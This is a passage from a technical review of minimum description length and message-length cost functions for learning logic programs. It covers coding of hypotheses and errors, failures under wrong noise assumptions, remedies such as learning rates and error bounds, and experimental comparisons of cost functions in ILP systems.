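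"f(X)" entails the same three examples as the prime rule, so it has the same parameters, coverage and labels. It doesn't need the 2 bits for naming a predicate, but picking three numbers out of ten takes 6.9 bits instead of 2. Its total is 20.4 bits, so the prime rule is better by 2.9 bits. Under the size-plus-errors cost, "f(X)" is better, with 2 units compared with 3 for the prime rule.

Neither message explains the data in Wallace and Georgeff's sense, because both are longer than a message that uses no hypothesis. Without a hypothesis, the sender could specify three numbers out of ten and use one bit for each label, for a total of 9.9 bits. The parameters and the coverage alone take 10.1 bits. In a large sample, the parameters make up a much smaller share of the message.

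### How the observer chooses, and from what

Like Muggleton's 1.32 bits, the 4.9 bits that the prime rule saves on the choice of examples depend on a sampling assumption. The code treats the entailed examples as a random selection from everything the program entails, and the rest as a random selection from everything else. This suits an experimenter who collects a certain number of positive and negative examples. If the observer instead draws three numbers blindly and then checks them, every selection has a probability of 1/120 whatever the hypothesis. The saving disappears, and the total code for "f(X)" is shorter by the 2 bits it takes to name prime.

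As with model complexity, the domain must be finite, and its size affects the result. If the domain were the numbers 0 to 99, the prime rule would save 6.1 bits instead of 4.9 on the same three examples.

Sharma and colleagues suggest restricting an infinite domain to the terms that occur in the data. The effect depends on what counts as data. If only the numbers in the three examples count, the domain is 2, 3 and 5. Both hypotheses then entail the whole domain, the selection takes 0 bits for each, and "f(X)" again gives the shorter total description, by 2 bits. If the numbers in the background facts also count, the domain is 0 to 9 and the prime rule gives the shorter description. A user who adds background facts about larger numbers therefore changes the evidence for the rule without adding an example.

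### A prior for general predicates

The prior for a predicate is its share of the background facts, so a predicate that is true of more things takes fewer bits to name. Naming prime takes 2 bits. The paper counts six facts each for even and odd but lists only five of each. With the 14 facts it lists, naming prime takes 1.8 bits. If a rule has two different conditions, the code subtracts one bit because their order makes no difference.

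This prior offsets the rest of the message, which favours narrow predicates. Suppose f(2) is the only example. Picking 2 from the four primes takes 2.00 bits, and picking it from the five even numbers takes 2.32. If all predicates had the same prior, the learner would prefer prime to even just because there are fewer primes. With 14 background facts, the generality prior adds 1.81 bits for prime and 1.49 for even, so the total is 3.81 bits for each.

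The tie is exact and does not depend on these numbers, because the prior of a one-condition rule is proportional to the number of statements it entails and the probability of a single example is inversely proportional to that number. With more examples, the likelihood outweighs the prior. If one predicate is true of 10 things and another of 100, and both fit the data, the prior favours the wider one by 3.3 bits. One example cancels this advantage, and two examples put the narrower predicate ahead by 3.5 bits. This agrees with the experiments, where the prior improved accuracy only for training sets of a single example.

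The prior measures how many facts someone has recorded, which may have little to do with how plausible a predicate is. If the background listed the even numbers up to 998 but the primes only up to 7, "even" would have 500 facts and "prime" would have 4, so the prior would favour "even" over "prime" by 7 bits. Sharma and colleagues suggest extending the prior with knowledge of the subject, which would let a user correct such imbalances.

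### From losses to probabilities

A more general method needs neither a wrapper nor a particular kind of noise. Grünwald, in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty*, his 1998 doctoral thesis, starts from any hypothesis H that predicts an outcome y from an input x, together with a loss that measures how bad the prediction is. He makes the probability of an outcome fall exponentially with its loss:

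P(y | x, H, β) = 2^(−β × loss) / Z(β)

Here β is a weight, and Z(β) is the sum of 2^(−β × loss) over all possible outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The thesis uses powers of e, which only rescales β.) The data cost for n examples is then

β × total loss + n log2 Z(β)

If the loss is the squared distance from a curve, this gives the normal distribution that statisticians usually assume for measurement errors. For a logic program, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Z(β) is then 1 + 2^−β, and the probability of an error is 1/(1 + 2^β). This is the same relation that gave the noise rate implied by the size-plus-errors cost.

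The weight determines how much the data count against the length of the hypothesis. At β = 0, every label takes one bit whatever the hypothesis predicts. As β grows, errors become more expensive, until in the limit a single error refutes the hypothesis, as in pure logic. Hypotheses A and B, with 20 and 60 bits of rules and 10 and 2 errors in 100 examples, show how much depends on it:

| Weight β | Implied error rate | Total for A | Total for B |
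|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 88.5 | 120.5 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 120.1 | 80.1 |
| 3.2 for A, 5.6 for B | 10% and 2% | 66.9 | 74.1 |

Grünwald criticises Rissanen's earlier proposal, which amounts to fixing the weight at 1 (1.44 in the units of this table). The choice is arbitrary, and with small samples it can lead to a hypothesis of very different complexity. He also considers two proposals, by Andrew Barron and Kenji Yamanishi, that adjust the balance to the sample size. Both have good properties in large samples, but he sees no clear way to interpret the resulting sums as code lengths.

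His own answer is to treat β as part of the hypothesis, estimate it from the data and include the bits needed to state it. The user then does not have to supply the noise rate, because it comes from the same examples as the rules. The last row of the table shows the result before adding the bits for β. For right-or-wrong losses, Grünwald shows that this method is nearly the same as the code that lists exceptions. That code took 70.6 bits for A and 78.9 for B, which is 3.7 and 4.8 bits more than in the last row.

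### What the weight means

A program by itself does not indicate how often it will be wrong. Grünwald imagines a company that fits a line to data and sells it to a client. Two data sets can have the same best line even if the points in one lie twice as far from it, so the client cannot tell from the line how good its predictions will be. The fitted weight supplies this information, because the expected loss under the fitted distribution equals the average loss on the sample. For example, a weight of 3.2 means the client can expect errors in about 10% of cases.

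Grünwald proves that this estimate is reliable even if no hypothesis is true, provided that the examples come independently from a fixed source, the loss is of this kind, and the family of hypotheses has a fixed number of bounded parameters. With enough data, the best-fitting pair of hypothesis and weight then approaches the smallest expected loss available in the family and estimates that loss correctly. The proof requires a positive weight. A negative weight means that the hypothesis is more useful when reversed, so a rule that is wrong 90% of the time can give a shorter code than one that is wrong 30% of the time, because its opposite is wrong only 10% of the time. The theorem does not cover the set of all logic programs, which has no fixed number of parameters.

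The objection that the original hypothesis has been replaced applies here too, and Grünwald replies to it in more detail. For any positive weight, a hypothesis gives higher probability to data on which it has a smaller loss, and with right-or-wrong losses, the hypothesis that makes the data most probable also makes the fewest errors. Converting losses to probabilities therefore preserves the comparisons based on loss and adds only a scale for weighing errors against program length.

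For the same reason, one should not believe everything the distribution implies. With an error rate of 10%, it gives two errors in a row a probability of 1%, but the true figure could be almost 10% if errors come in clusters. Grünwald regards the overall error rate as a safe conclusion and the probability of two errors in a row as a risky one, because only the second depends on the errors being independent.

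The code is a sensible choice even if the errors are not independent. Suppose we know only that a program errs 10% of the time on average. Grünwald proves, for hypotheses that predict outcomes without inputs, that no other code has a shorter expected length in the worst case consistent with such knowledge. For right-or-wrong labels, that worst case is 0.47 bits per label. If all the errors occurred on large numbers, a code designed for that pattern would be shorter, but it would do worse if the errors occurred elsewhere.

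If false positives and false negatives have different losses, Z(β) depends on whether the program entails the example. Suppose that a false negative has a loss of 3, a false positive has a loss of 1, and β is 1. Z(β) is then 1.5 for an entailed example and 1.125 for any other, so each entailed example adds about 0.4 bits more, even if the program classifies both correctly. A cost function that only multiplies false negatives by three omits this extra term, so it is not a code length, and it favours programs that entail more. Grünwald's theorems exclude such losses by requiring Z(β) to be the same for every input. Sharma and colleagues' two parameters allow for unequal losses directly. In the number task, they are equivalent to weights of 2.9 bits for a false positive and 2.6 for a false negative, and the label code includes the extra term.

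Grünwald called this part of the thesis very preliminary. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) deals mostly with hypotheses that are already probabilistic and warns that existing MDL methods for classification can perform poorly.

The method also assigns probabilities only to the labels, because it takes the inputs as given. With only positive examples, it therefore prefers "f(X)" to the prime rule, as the size-plus-errors cost does, unless we add an assumption about how the observer chose the numbers.

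## When the assumed noise is wrong

An exceptions code and the weight β that turns errors into probabilities both assume that a program is equally likely to be wrong on every example. Real exceptions are often concentrated in one part of the data. This mismatch can waste bits, and in the worst case MDL keeps selecting a poor program no matter how many examples there are.

### When one of the hypotheses is true

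In 1991, Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved that MDL with a two-part code eventually selects the hypothesis that assigns the true probabilities if three conditions hold. The examples come independently from a fixed source, the hypotheses are countable and include the true one, and the code gives that hypothesis a finite length that doesn't change with the sample size. A program assigns the true probabilities only if every label matches its verdict except for random reversals that are equally likely on every example.

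The proof depends on how rarely a false hypothesis encodes the data in fewer bits than the true one by chance. If hypothesis T is true, the probability that a particular rival encodes the data in at least K fewer bits is at most 2^−K. A rival whose own description is K bits longer than T's must save at least K bits on the data to be chosen over T. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of these probabilities over all rivals with very long descriptions is therefore close to zero. Only finitely many rivals have short descriptions, and with enough data T is eventually chosen over all of them, because each needs more bits per example than T on average.

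Convergence can require a very large sample. Grünwald and Roos report that good rates of convergence follow if the sum of 2^−ηL(H) over all hypotheses is finite for some η below 1, which is stricter than the Kraft inequality. Zhu and Srebro (2025) point out in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* that without such a restriction, no single sample size is large enough for every code and source. If the true program is wrong on 20% of examples, the worst-case error over codes and sources stays above 20% even in large samples, though it does not exceed 32% in the limit.

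### Easy and hard examples

The guarantee no longer holds when no hypothesis is true. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves this with a constructed learning problem. A fair coin determines whether each example has the property f, and each example also has an endless list of yes-or-no features. The hypotheses are rules of the form "f(X) if feature_k(X)", one for each feature. Here the good rule, rule 0, is wrong on 20% of examples and each of the other, bad rules is wrong on 30%, though the construction works for a range of error rates.

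Six in ten examples are hard, and the rest are easy. On an easy example, every rule is right. On a hard one, each bad rule is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the others, while the good rule is wrong a third of the time. (In another version, the good rule is wrong equally often on easy and hard examples, and the outcome is the same.)

A sample of 1,000 examples contains about 600 hard ones. A given bad rule classifies all of them correctly with probability 2^−600. Since the list of rules is endless, a rule that makes no errors on the sample should appear at around number 2^600. Naming it takes about 600 bits, plus a few to give the number's length, and it has no exceptions. The good rule takes only a bit or so to name, but locating its 200 exceptions takes 717 bits.

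The next table gives the message lengths for typical samples. The code uses one bit to state whether the rule is the good one and, if it is not, encodes the rule's number with a method Grünwald and Langford suggest. Both columns omit the bits that encode the number of exceptions, since every rule needs the same number of these bits.

| Examples | Good rule | First bad rule without errors |
|---|---|---|
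| 100 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
| 1,000 | 717.9 | 619.5 |
| 10,000 | 7,213.6 | 6,026.1 |

The good rule's message grows by about 0.72 bits per example and the bad rule's by only 0.60, so more data increases the bad rule's advantage. A bad rule that has fit every example by chance soon makes an error on new ones, but another rule further down the list still has none. Any bad rule MDL selects will be wrong on 30% of future examples.

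The bound on lucky rivals fails here. If the good rule's errors were equally likely on all examples, a particular rival would have at most a 2^−700 chance of saving 700 bits. The actual chance is about 2^−600, so a lucky rival appears early enough in the list that naming it takes fewer bits than it saves.

### How large the gap can be

Let H(μ) be the number of bits per label that an error rate of μ requires, so that H(0.2) is 0.722. Grünwald and Langford's construction works whenever the bad rules' error rate is below H(μ)/2, where μ is the error rate of the good rule. If the good rule has 20% errors, the bad rules can have almost 36.1%, which is the largest gap between good and bad rules that the construction allows. A modified construction makes a Bayesian classifier that averages over all rules fail too, with an error rate of up to 25.9% when 20% is achievable. Grünwald and Langford suspect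 that this classifier's true worst case is as bad as MDL's, and that MML also fails on such problems.

A correct prior over rules does not help, because the mistake is in the step from rules to probabilities. The result still holds if someone first draws the best rule at random from the prior and then builds the learning problem around it.

Zhu and Srebro have since found the exact worst-case error for MDL, which is 1 − 2^−H(μ), or 39.4% when the good rule is wrong 20% of the time. In their construction, no data point is easier or harder than another, because each bad rule is wrong equally often everywhere and independently of the others given the label. The noise assumption still fails, because a majority vote of many bad rules would reveal the label, which makes the good rule's errors predictable from the features. The assumption can therefore be wrong even when errors don't concentrate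 in a subgroup.

### What the counterexample requires

The failure can occur only when there are infinitely many rules to choose from. With finitely many, MDL eventually finds the best one, but until the sample size reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of rules, it can still do worse than a method that penalizes long descriptions more heavily.

The hypothesis code must also give short names to rules far down the list. If naming rule k takes d log2 k bits, the bad rules' error rate has to be below H(μ)/(2d). With Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers (d = 2), the construction produces no gap for a good rule with 20% errors, because the limit is 18%. For a good rule with 5% errors, the bad rules can still have error rates up to 7.2%.

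The theorem concerns classification errors. MDL does find the shortest message for the data at hand, but the lucky rule encodes future data poorly because it predicts no errors and then makes many. A Bayesian mixture avoids this problem. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider standard Bayes fine for anyone interested only in code length.

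Even a predictor that compresses future data better can classify it worse. Grünwald and Langford describe three rules that are each wrong a third of the time. On every example, one rule chosen at random is right, and the other two give the same answer, which is right half the time. A single rule with its error rate encodes a label in 0.92 bits on average. An equal mixture of the three uses only 0.79 bits, because all three agree on half the examples and are then always right. On the other half, the two wrong rules outvote the right one, so the mixture misclassifies 50% of examples, compared with 33% for a single rule.

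When some people called their learning problem unnatural, Grünwald and Langford agreed that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but argued that related problems might arise. Grünwald and van Ommen then found one in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, about half the data points scatter around a horizontal line, and the rest lie exactly on it at (0,0). The model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, Bayesian averaging produces a curve that follows the noise, and larger samples move the posterior towards still more complex polynomials. Without the points at (0,0), Bayesian averaging works well. Grünwald and Roos cite a 2016 thesis in which Rianne de Heide found the same problem in some real data sets.

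### Giving the data less weight

One remedy is to multiply the data cost by a learning rate η below 1 and minimise

L(H) + η L(D|H)

In Bayesian terms, this raises the likelihood to the power η. With η = 0.5 and 1,000 examples from the constructed problem, the good rule's total falls from 717.9 to 359.5 bits. The lucky rule stays at 619.5 bits because it has no exceptions to down-weight. Rules that are only partly lucky are easier to find, but even the best of them totals more than 400 bits. In general, a small enough η can restore a version of the bound on lucky rivals, with the best available hypothesis in place of the true one.

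The right learning rate η depends on the unknown source, so Grünwald, in *The Safe Bayesian* (2012), chooses it from the data. For each candidate rate, the method goes through the examples in order and predicts each one with a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior given the earlier examples. It then selects the rate with the smallest total expected loss. The random draw matters because an average of many poor hypotheses can have a short code length, which hides how poor each one is. For the same reason, standard Bayesian or MDL methods cannot learn η. In the regression experiment, the safe method chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well.

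Zhu and Srebro work out how much a fixed learning rate can achieve. They put the weight on the hypothesis cost instead, but doubling that cost ranks hypotheses exactly as halving the data cost does. If the best hypothesis has 20% errors, their formulas give these worst cases for unlimited data:

| Learning rate | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63.2% |
| 1 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | 21.2% |

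No fixed rate closes the gap completely, so the rate has to fall as the sample grows, for example in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. If it falls as fast as 1/n, the hypothesis cost can outweigh the data, and the error rate can approach 50%. The first row matches Quinlan and Rivest's experiment with the multiplier c = 2. That setting improved accuracy on two data sets, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical problems.

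Statisticians have not settled on a way to choose the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and Martin, who found that no single method reliably copes with severely wrong models. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls the field "new and fast moving". He also reviews Gibbs posteriors, which replace the data cost with any loss multiplied by a weight. If the loss is the number of errors, the most probable program minimises its code length plus a fixed penalty per error. The size-plus-errors cost has this form, so it can be used without assuming uniform noise. But Jewson points out that a loss has no natural scale, so the user still has to calibrate the penalty.

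### Selecting by an error bound

Another remedy is to select the hypothesis with the lowest upper limit on its true error rate. The Occam bound for hypotheses with errors provides such a limit without assuming that errors are equally likely on every example. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method approaches the best achievable error rate for every source and every prior that gives each hypothesis a positive probability. They set the bound's failure probability to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples from the constructed problem, the limit is 26.2% for the good rule and 46.7% for the lucky one. Every bad rule has a true error rate of 30%, so the method can select one only if the bound fails.

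PAC-Bayes bounds extend this approach to hypotheses drawn at random from a posterior. In these bounds, a measure of how far the posterior is from the prior replaces the code length. For a single hypothesis, Zhu and Srebro use a tighter bound of this kind to prove that their worst cases are the worst possible.

The Occam bound penalizes long descriptions more heavily than a two-part message does, roughly as a learning rate proportional to 1/√n would. This protects against a wrong noise assumption, but when the assumption is correct, the bound needs more data before it accepts longer rules with fewer errors, as it did with hypotheses A and B.

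### Exceptions that cluster

Irregular verbs show how the problem could affect a logic program. Suppose a sample of 1,000 verbs includes 300 common ones, and the rule "regular(X) if verb(X)" is wrong about 100 of the common verbs and right about the other 900. Suppose also that the background knowledge doesn't help predict which common verbs are irregular. A rich language may still contain a program that classifies all 300 correctly by luck. Selecting it from 2^300 possibilities takes about 300 bits.

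| How the message lists exceptions | Plain rule | Lucky program |
|---|---|---|
| one list for all verbs | 474.4 | 310.0 |
| one list for common verbs, one for the rest | 288.8 | 317.7 |

These figures leave out the few bits needed for the plain rule and for describing the subgroup. With a single list, MDL selects the lucky program. On new verbs from the same source, that program gets half of the common ones wrong, or 15% of all verbs, while the plain rule gets 10% wrong. The size-plus-errors cost can make the same mistake. At five bits per literal, the lucky program has about 60 literals and no errors, so it costs about 60, while the plain rule costs 102.

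With two lists, the plain rule gives the shortest message as long as describing the subgroup takes fewer than about 21 bits, and a single predicate such as common(X) should take far fewer. Grünwald and Langford think their result mostly doesn't apply to codes with a separate list for each leaf of a decision tree, such as Quinlan and Rivest's, because trees of unlimited depth can then represent almost any pattern of noise. However, this makes the set of hypotheses much larger, which may mean more data is needed. An unnecessary list adds little to the message. If the 100 exceptions were spread evenly over two halves of the sample, using two lists would add only 4.4 bits.

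Sharma and colleagues' two error rates do not provide this protection, because the plain rule entails every verb and so uses only one rate. The sender can make a separate list only if the language can describe the subgroup. If it can't, a lower learning rate still helps in this example. Halving the number of bits counted for the data gives the plain rule 237 bits and the lucky program 305.

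## How the cost functions perform in experiments

The results of an experiment with a cost function also depend on the search that minimises it, the rule language and the sample. Early ILP systems built programs one rule at a time, so a poor result could come from the search rather than the cost function. Newer systems find exact minima, which makes it possible to compare the cost functions directly. In these comparisons, no cost function is best in all cases. The one that adds program size to the number of errors does well on large, balanced samples and badly when positive examples are scarce.

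### Compression as a test of significance

The first ILP systems used statistical tests borrowed from decision trees and similar methods to decide whether a rule was more than a coincidence. Muggleton and colleagues objected in 1992 that these tests ignored how useful the background knowledge was. A test based only on coverage gives the same score to a two-literal rule and a thirty-literal rule if each covers twelve positive examples and no negative ones. But there are far more thirty-literal rules, so one of them is much more likely to fit by chance. A test based on compression scores the longer rule lower, and it favors background predicates that make a rule short.

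The test, which used the proof-based code, was tried in three domains. It identified more significant rules than the other tests and reliably treated artificially added noise as incompressible. However, this kind of test can reject correct theories when data are scarce, as the proof-based code did in the network task. It also shows only whether a pattern is real, not which of several programs will predict best.

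### One penalty for every sample size

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, studied prediction on a problem simple enough that they could find the best-fitting hypothesis of every complexity. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1. The true function divides the line into 100 equal intervals, alternately positive and negative, and noise reverses 20% of the labels. A hypothesis specifies where the label switches, and its complexity is the number of switches. The MDL message encodes where the switches fall among the examples, then lists the examples that the hypothesis labels incorrectly.

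The experiments compared MDL with two other ways of choosing the number of switches. Vladimir Vapnik's guaranteed risk minimisation adds an allowance for complexity to the error rate on the sample. The allowance is based on a theoretical limit on how misleading that rate can be. Cross-validation sets aside some of the examples (a tenth in these experiments), learns from the rest, and selects the hypothesis with the fewest errors on those set aside.

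With fewer than about 1,000 examples, MDL predicted best. Between 1,000 and 2,500, Vapnik's method was considerably better, and above 2,500 all three performed about equally well. Cross-validation was not the best method at any sample size, but it stayed fairly close to the best one.

MDL did badly in the middle range because the shortest message came from a hypothesis that reproduced all the noise. With m examples, a function needs about 0.32m + 36 switches to fit every label. The entropy formula that Kearns and colleagues use gives these approximate message lengths:

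| Examples | Switches needed to fit every label | Bits with that function | Bits with the true function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 196 | 483 | 722 |
| 2,000 | 676 | 1,846 | 2,017 |
| 4,000 | 1,316 | 3,656 | 3,562 |

At 500 examples, MDL chose too many switches, but Vapnik's method did worse, choosing only about 40. By 4,000 examples, the true function gives the shorter message. In the experiment, MDL recovered at about 2,500 examples, earlier than expected from these figures, because the best-fitting function with 100 switches also fits some of the wrong labels and so has fewer exceptions than the true function.

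A wrong noise assumption cannot explain why MDL took so long to stop fitting the noise, because every label was equally likely to be wrong, as the exceptions code assumes. The true function was also among the hypotheses. The delay grew with the noise rate, and when 40% of labels were wrong, MDL was still fitting the noise at 15,000 examples.

Changing the weight of the complexity penalty replaced one kind of error with another. When Kearns and colleagues halved the penalty in Vapnik's method, it did better on small samples but then overfitted for longer than MDL had. When they increased the penalty in MDL, it added too few switches. Lowering the learning rate, the remedy for noise that is not uniform, has the same drawback because it also gives the hypothesis cost more weight.

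They also proved a limit on any method that scores a hypothesis only by its error rate on the sample and its complexity relative to the sample size, with lower values of both being better. For any sample size, there are two problems such that every method of this kind does badly on at least one. The limit applies to the size-plus-errors cost, because dividing that cost by the number of examples gives such a score.

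In one problem, every true label is negative, but noise reverses some of them. Adding switches to a hypothesis steadily reduces its errors on the sample, although the best hypothesis has none. In the other, each example is a string of bits, and its label depends on whether the number of 1s among the first m/2 bits is odd. Hypotheses do no better than guessing until they use all m/2 bits, at which point they make no errors. To succeed here, a method must choose an errorless hypothesis of complexity m/2 over simple ones with many errors. Kearns and colleagues adjust the error rates so that a method that makes this tradeoff overfits in the noisy problem.

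Cross-validation succeeds on both problems because it measures errors on examples the learner hasn't seen. Its own weakness is that the learner may have needed the examples set aside for testing. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they have to tune the two problems to a particular sample size and that such sudden improvements may be unusual in practice. The theorem therefore rules out only a penalty that does well on every possible problem, and doesn't show that a penalty will fail on ordinary ILP tasks.

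### MaxSynth with noisy labels

Hocquette and colleagues tested their system MaxSynth, which minimises program size plus errors, on 42 tasks. They compared it with Popper, which doesn't tolerate errors, and with Aleph, which ignores program size by default. They also tested Wahlig's system NoisyPopper, which performed poorly. Each system had 20 minutes per task, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

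In most of the tasks, they could reverse a chosen share of the training labels. The next table gives the accuracy on new examples, in per cent, with 0%, 10% and 20% of the labels reversed:

| Task | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules of rock-paper-scissors | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 63, 59 | 100, 73, 50 |
| a hidden rule in the game Zendo | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 64, 58 | 100, 65, 60 |
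| lists of even numbers | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 52, 51 | 57, 52, 51 |
| a simple game with an eleven-literal program | 75, 65, 58 | 100, 76, 68 | 100, 85, 73 |

With 30% of the labels reversed in rock-paper-scissors, MaxSynth still scored above 90%, while the other two scored below 55%. Over all 42 tasks, MaxSynth was significantly better than Popper on 25 and significantly worse on 4.

The comparison with Popper is better evidence about the cost function than the comparison with Aleph, because MaxSynth is a modified version of Popper and used the same language for each task. Aleph builds programs rule by rule and does poorly with recursion, which explains its 57% on lists of even numbers even without noise. It also ran out of time on two tasks about relations between words and returned no program. On the four real-world tasks, which concern drugs for Alzheimer's disease, MaxSynth scored between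 63% and 76%. Aleph did better on one of them, predicting toxicity with 83% accuracy compared with MaxSynth's 74%.

If a literal takes five bits, weighting literals and errors equally amounts to assuming that about 3% of labels are wrong, yet MaxSynth often found an accurate program when 20% were wrong. The exact weight matters little when the correct program makes far fewer errors than any short alternative.

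In the last task in the table, MaxSynth selected a five-literal program with two errors instead of the correct one. Even without noise, the short program was only 75% accurate, while Popper found the correct program and scored 100%. With four times as many examples of the same kind, the short program would have made eight errors, raising its cost to 13. MaxSynth would then have preferred the correct program.

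MaxSynth needs its limits on program length to find exact minima in a reasonable time:

| Task | Seconds without the limits | Seconds with them |
|---|---|---|
| lists of even numbers | 770 | 7 |
| reversing a list | over 1,200 | 45 |
| toxicity of Alzheimer's drugs | over 1,200 | 61 |
| rock-paper-scissors, 20% noise | 193 | 66 |

The limits never reduced accuracy. Much of the remaining time goes into proving that a program is the best one. On the toxicity task, MaxSynth found the best program in 13 seconds and needed another 48 seconds to prove that no other program had a lower cost.

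### Seven cost functions on the same tasks

To isolate the effect of the cost function, Hocquette and Cropper adapted Popper to minimise each of seven cost functions exactly. They tested it on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including game rules, image puzzles, drug chemistry and text transformations. On each task, Popper had the same examples and language for every cost function, and no time limit. Differences in accuracy therefore come from the cost functions and from how Popper chooses between programs with equal costs.

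| Name | What it minimises | Domains where it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ErrorSize | all errors, then size | 15 |
| MDL | errors plus size | 10 |
| FpFnSize | false positives, then false negatives, then size | 8 |
| Error | all errors | 7 |
| FnFpSize | false negatives, then false positives, then size | 5 |
| FpFn | false positives, then false negatives | 4 |
| FnFp | false negatives, then false positives | 3 |

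The last column adds up to more than 25 because of ties. "Then" means that a later quantity only decides between programs that are equal on the earlier ones. For instance, a program with one more error never has a lower cost under ErrorSize, however few literals it has, but it does under MDL if it has at least two fewer literals.

MDL ranked first in more domains than any cost function except ErrorSize, but its mean accuracy was 83%, compared with 88% for Error and 87% for ErrorSize. It also had the lowest balanced accuracy of the seven cost functions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative ones, so a program that rejects every example scores 50% however rare the positive examples are.

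MDL scored poorly on this measure because it often missed positive examples, but its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was among the three highest. This fits the finding from 1992 that a rule that compresses the examples is rarely a coincidence. Hocquette and Cropper recommend MDL or FpFn when false positives are the more serious error, and FnFp when false negatives are.

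Error probably did so well because each task's restricted language limited the form of rules, which had some of the same effect as a size penalty. Without such limits, a learner minimizing Error could choose a list of the positive examples, since that also makes no errors. Hocquette and Cropper leave the effect of different languages to future research.

The averages also give every domain equal weight. Four of the 25 domains contain over 90% of the tasks, while eight contain only one task each. One unusual data set can therefore affect the overall mean as much as 400 image puzzles.

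### Few positive examples and many

With fewer than ten positive examples, MDL did significantly worse than the other costs. Under this cost, a program has to cover more positive examples than it has literals. The text-transformation tasks have five positive examples each, so this rules out every program with more than four literals. MDL learned nothing on a task about satellite battery faults, which also had fewer than ten positive examples.

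With fewer than 100 positive examples, FnFp and FnFpSize were the most accurate because they cover as many positive examples as possible. With more than 100, MDL was the best of the seven cost functions. Hocquette and Cropper therefore suggest trying Error and FnFp when positive examples are scarce, and Error and MDL when there are many. MDL is worth trying alongside another cost function because its results differ most from the rest. Its accuracies across domains correlated at most 0.65 with those of any other cost function, while those of Error and ErrorSize correlated at 1.00.

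These figures compare different domains, not samples of different sizes from one domain, so other differences between the domains may contribute. Noisy data show a similar pattern, though. MDL beat Error and ErrorSize on five noisy domains, among them the Alzheimer's tasks and three about whether chemicals cause cancer. All five have at least 100 positive examples and a similar number of negative ones. MDL lost on four others, including the satellite task and one with about 24,600 negative examples and only 64 positive ones.

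### A useful rule that did not compress

That last task, UW-CSE, uses a database of the academics, publications and courses in a computer science department at the University of Washington. ErrorSize found a five-literal program that covers five positive examples and two negative ones. It reduces the number of errors by three, but its literals outweigh this gain:

| Hypothesis | False negatives | False positives | Size | Size plus errors |
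|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 64 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| five-literal program | 59 | 2 | 5 | 66 |

Hocquette and Cropper explain that MDL rejects the program because it doesn't compress the positive examples. That is true under the size-plus-errors cost, but a code measured in bits can give a different answer. Each exception takes more bits to locate in a larger sample, and this one has 24,649 examples.

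If the sender uses Quinlan and Rivest's exceptions code and puts all the exceptions in a single list, reducing their number from 64 to 61 saves 25.8 bits. At five bits per literal, the program takes 25 bits to state, so it shortens the message by only 0.8 bits. The program also identifies a group of seven examples in which positives are common. If the sender lists the exceptions in this group separately from the rest, the saving rises to 35.8 bits, and the program shortens the message as long as a literal takes no more than seven bits.

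The rejection is therefore a result of the fixed weight given to exceptions, not of the MDL principle. Likewise, the 83% average is a result for one code, which weights literals and errors equally, and not for MDL in general. Hocquette and Cropper suggest testing weighted costs on unbalanced data. But a better code would not remove every difficulty with small samples. Kearns and colleagues measured both parts of their message in bits, and MDL still overfitted for a time.

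### When smaller programs help

Hocquette and Cropper also tested whether it helps to break ties in error by choosing the smallest program. They compared Error with ErrorSize, FnFp with FnFpSize, and FpFn with FpFnSize. Choosing the smallest program made a significant difference on synthetic data, where it usually improved accuracy, but not on real-world data.

Adding program size to a cost function mostly had small effects on accuracy. Adding it to Error raised accuracy by one percentage point on Zendo and lowered it by four on the Alzheimer's tasks. Adding it to FnFp raised accuracy by three points on text transformations, where short recursive programs generalise well, and lowered it by eight on a set of facts about sports. In many domains accuracy did not change, because the longer programs only contained redundant conditions and covered the same examples.

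Hocquette and Cropper offer the likely explanation that people who design synthetic tasks tend to build them around simple rules. This agrees with Norton's view that a short description is a good guide only when someone has chosen the language to suit the subject. In Zendo, a player invents a rule in the vocabulary of the game, so the true rule is usually short. There is no similar reason to expect a drug's toxicity to have a short definition in terms of the recorded chemical properties.

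This part of the study tests size only as a tie-breaker, so it doesn't show whether a shorter program is worth more errors, which is the trade-off that distinguishes MDL from ErrorSize.

### A cost based on message length

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a more complete code does better than the sum of size and errors. Their MML cost measures the program, the choice of examples and the labels in bits. They used 30 tasks from four families: Alzheimer's drugs, Zendo, one-dimensional image puzzles, and trains that travel east or west. The MML cost is hard to minimise exactly, so in most experiments they generated 10,000 random programs for each task and picked the program with the lowest cost under each cost function. They measured balanced accuracy and repeated every experiment ten times.

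On the standard versions of the tasks, the two costs showed no significant difference. There was still none when Sharma and colleagues added noise by reassigning between 10% and 50% of the labels at random, which left about half of those labels correct. They suggest that they set the expected noise too low in their prior and that a better prior would improve the results. Both costs were also used to choose from the same random programs, which limits how much their results could differ.

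Differences appeared when the samples were small or unbalanced. Sharma and colleagues drew training sets of eight sizes, from 1 to 500 examples, from the same tasks, which isolates the effect of sample size better than a comparison between domains. The MML cost was significantly more accurate at every size, and by more than four percentage points at five of the eight. With a single example, it led by 6.8 points. The preference for general predicates seems to explain most of that lead, since replacing it with equal priors reduced accuracy by 6.6 points.

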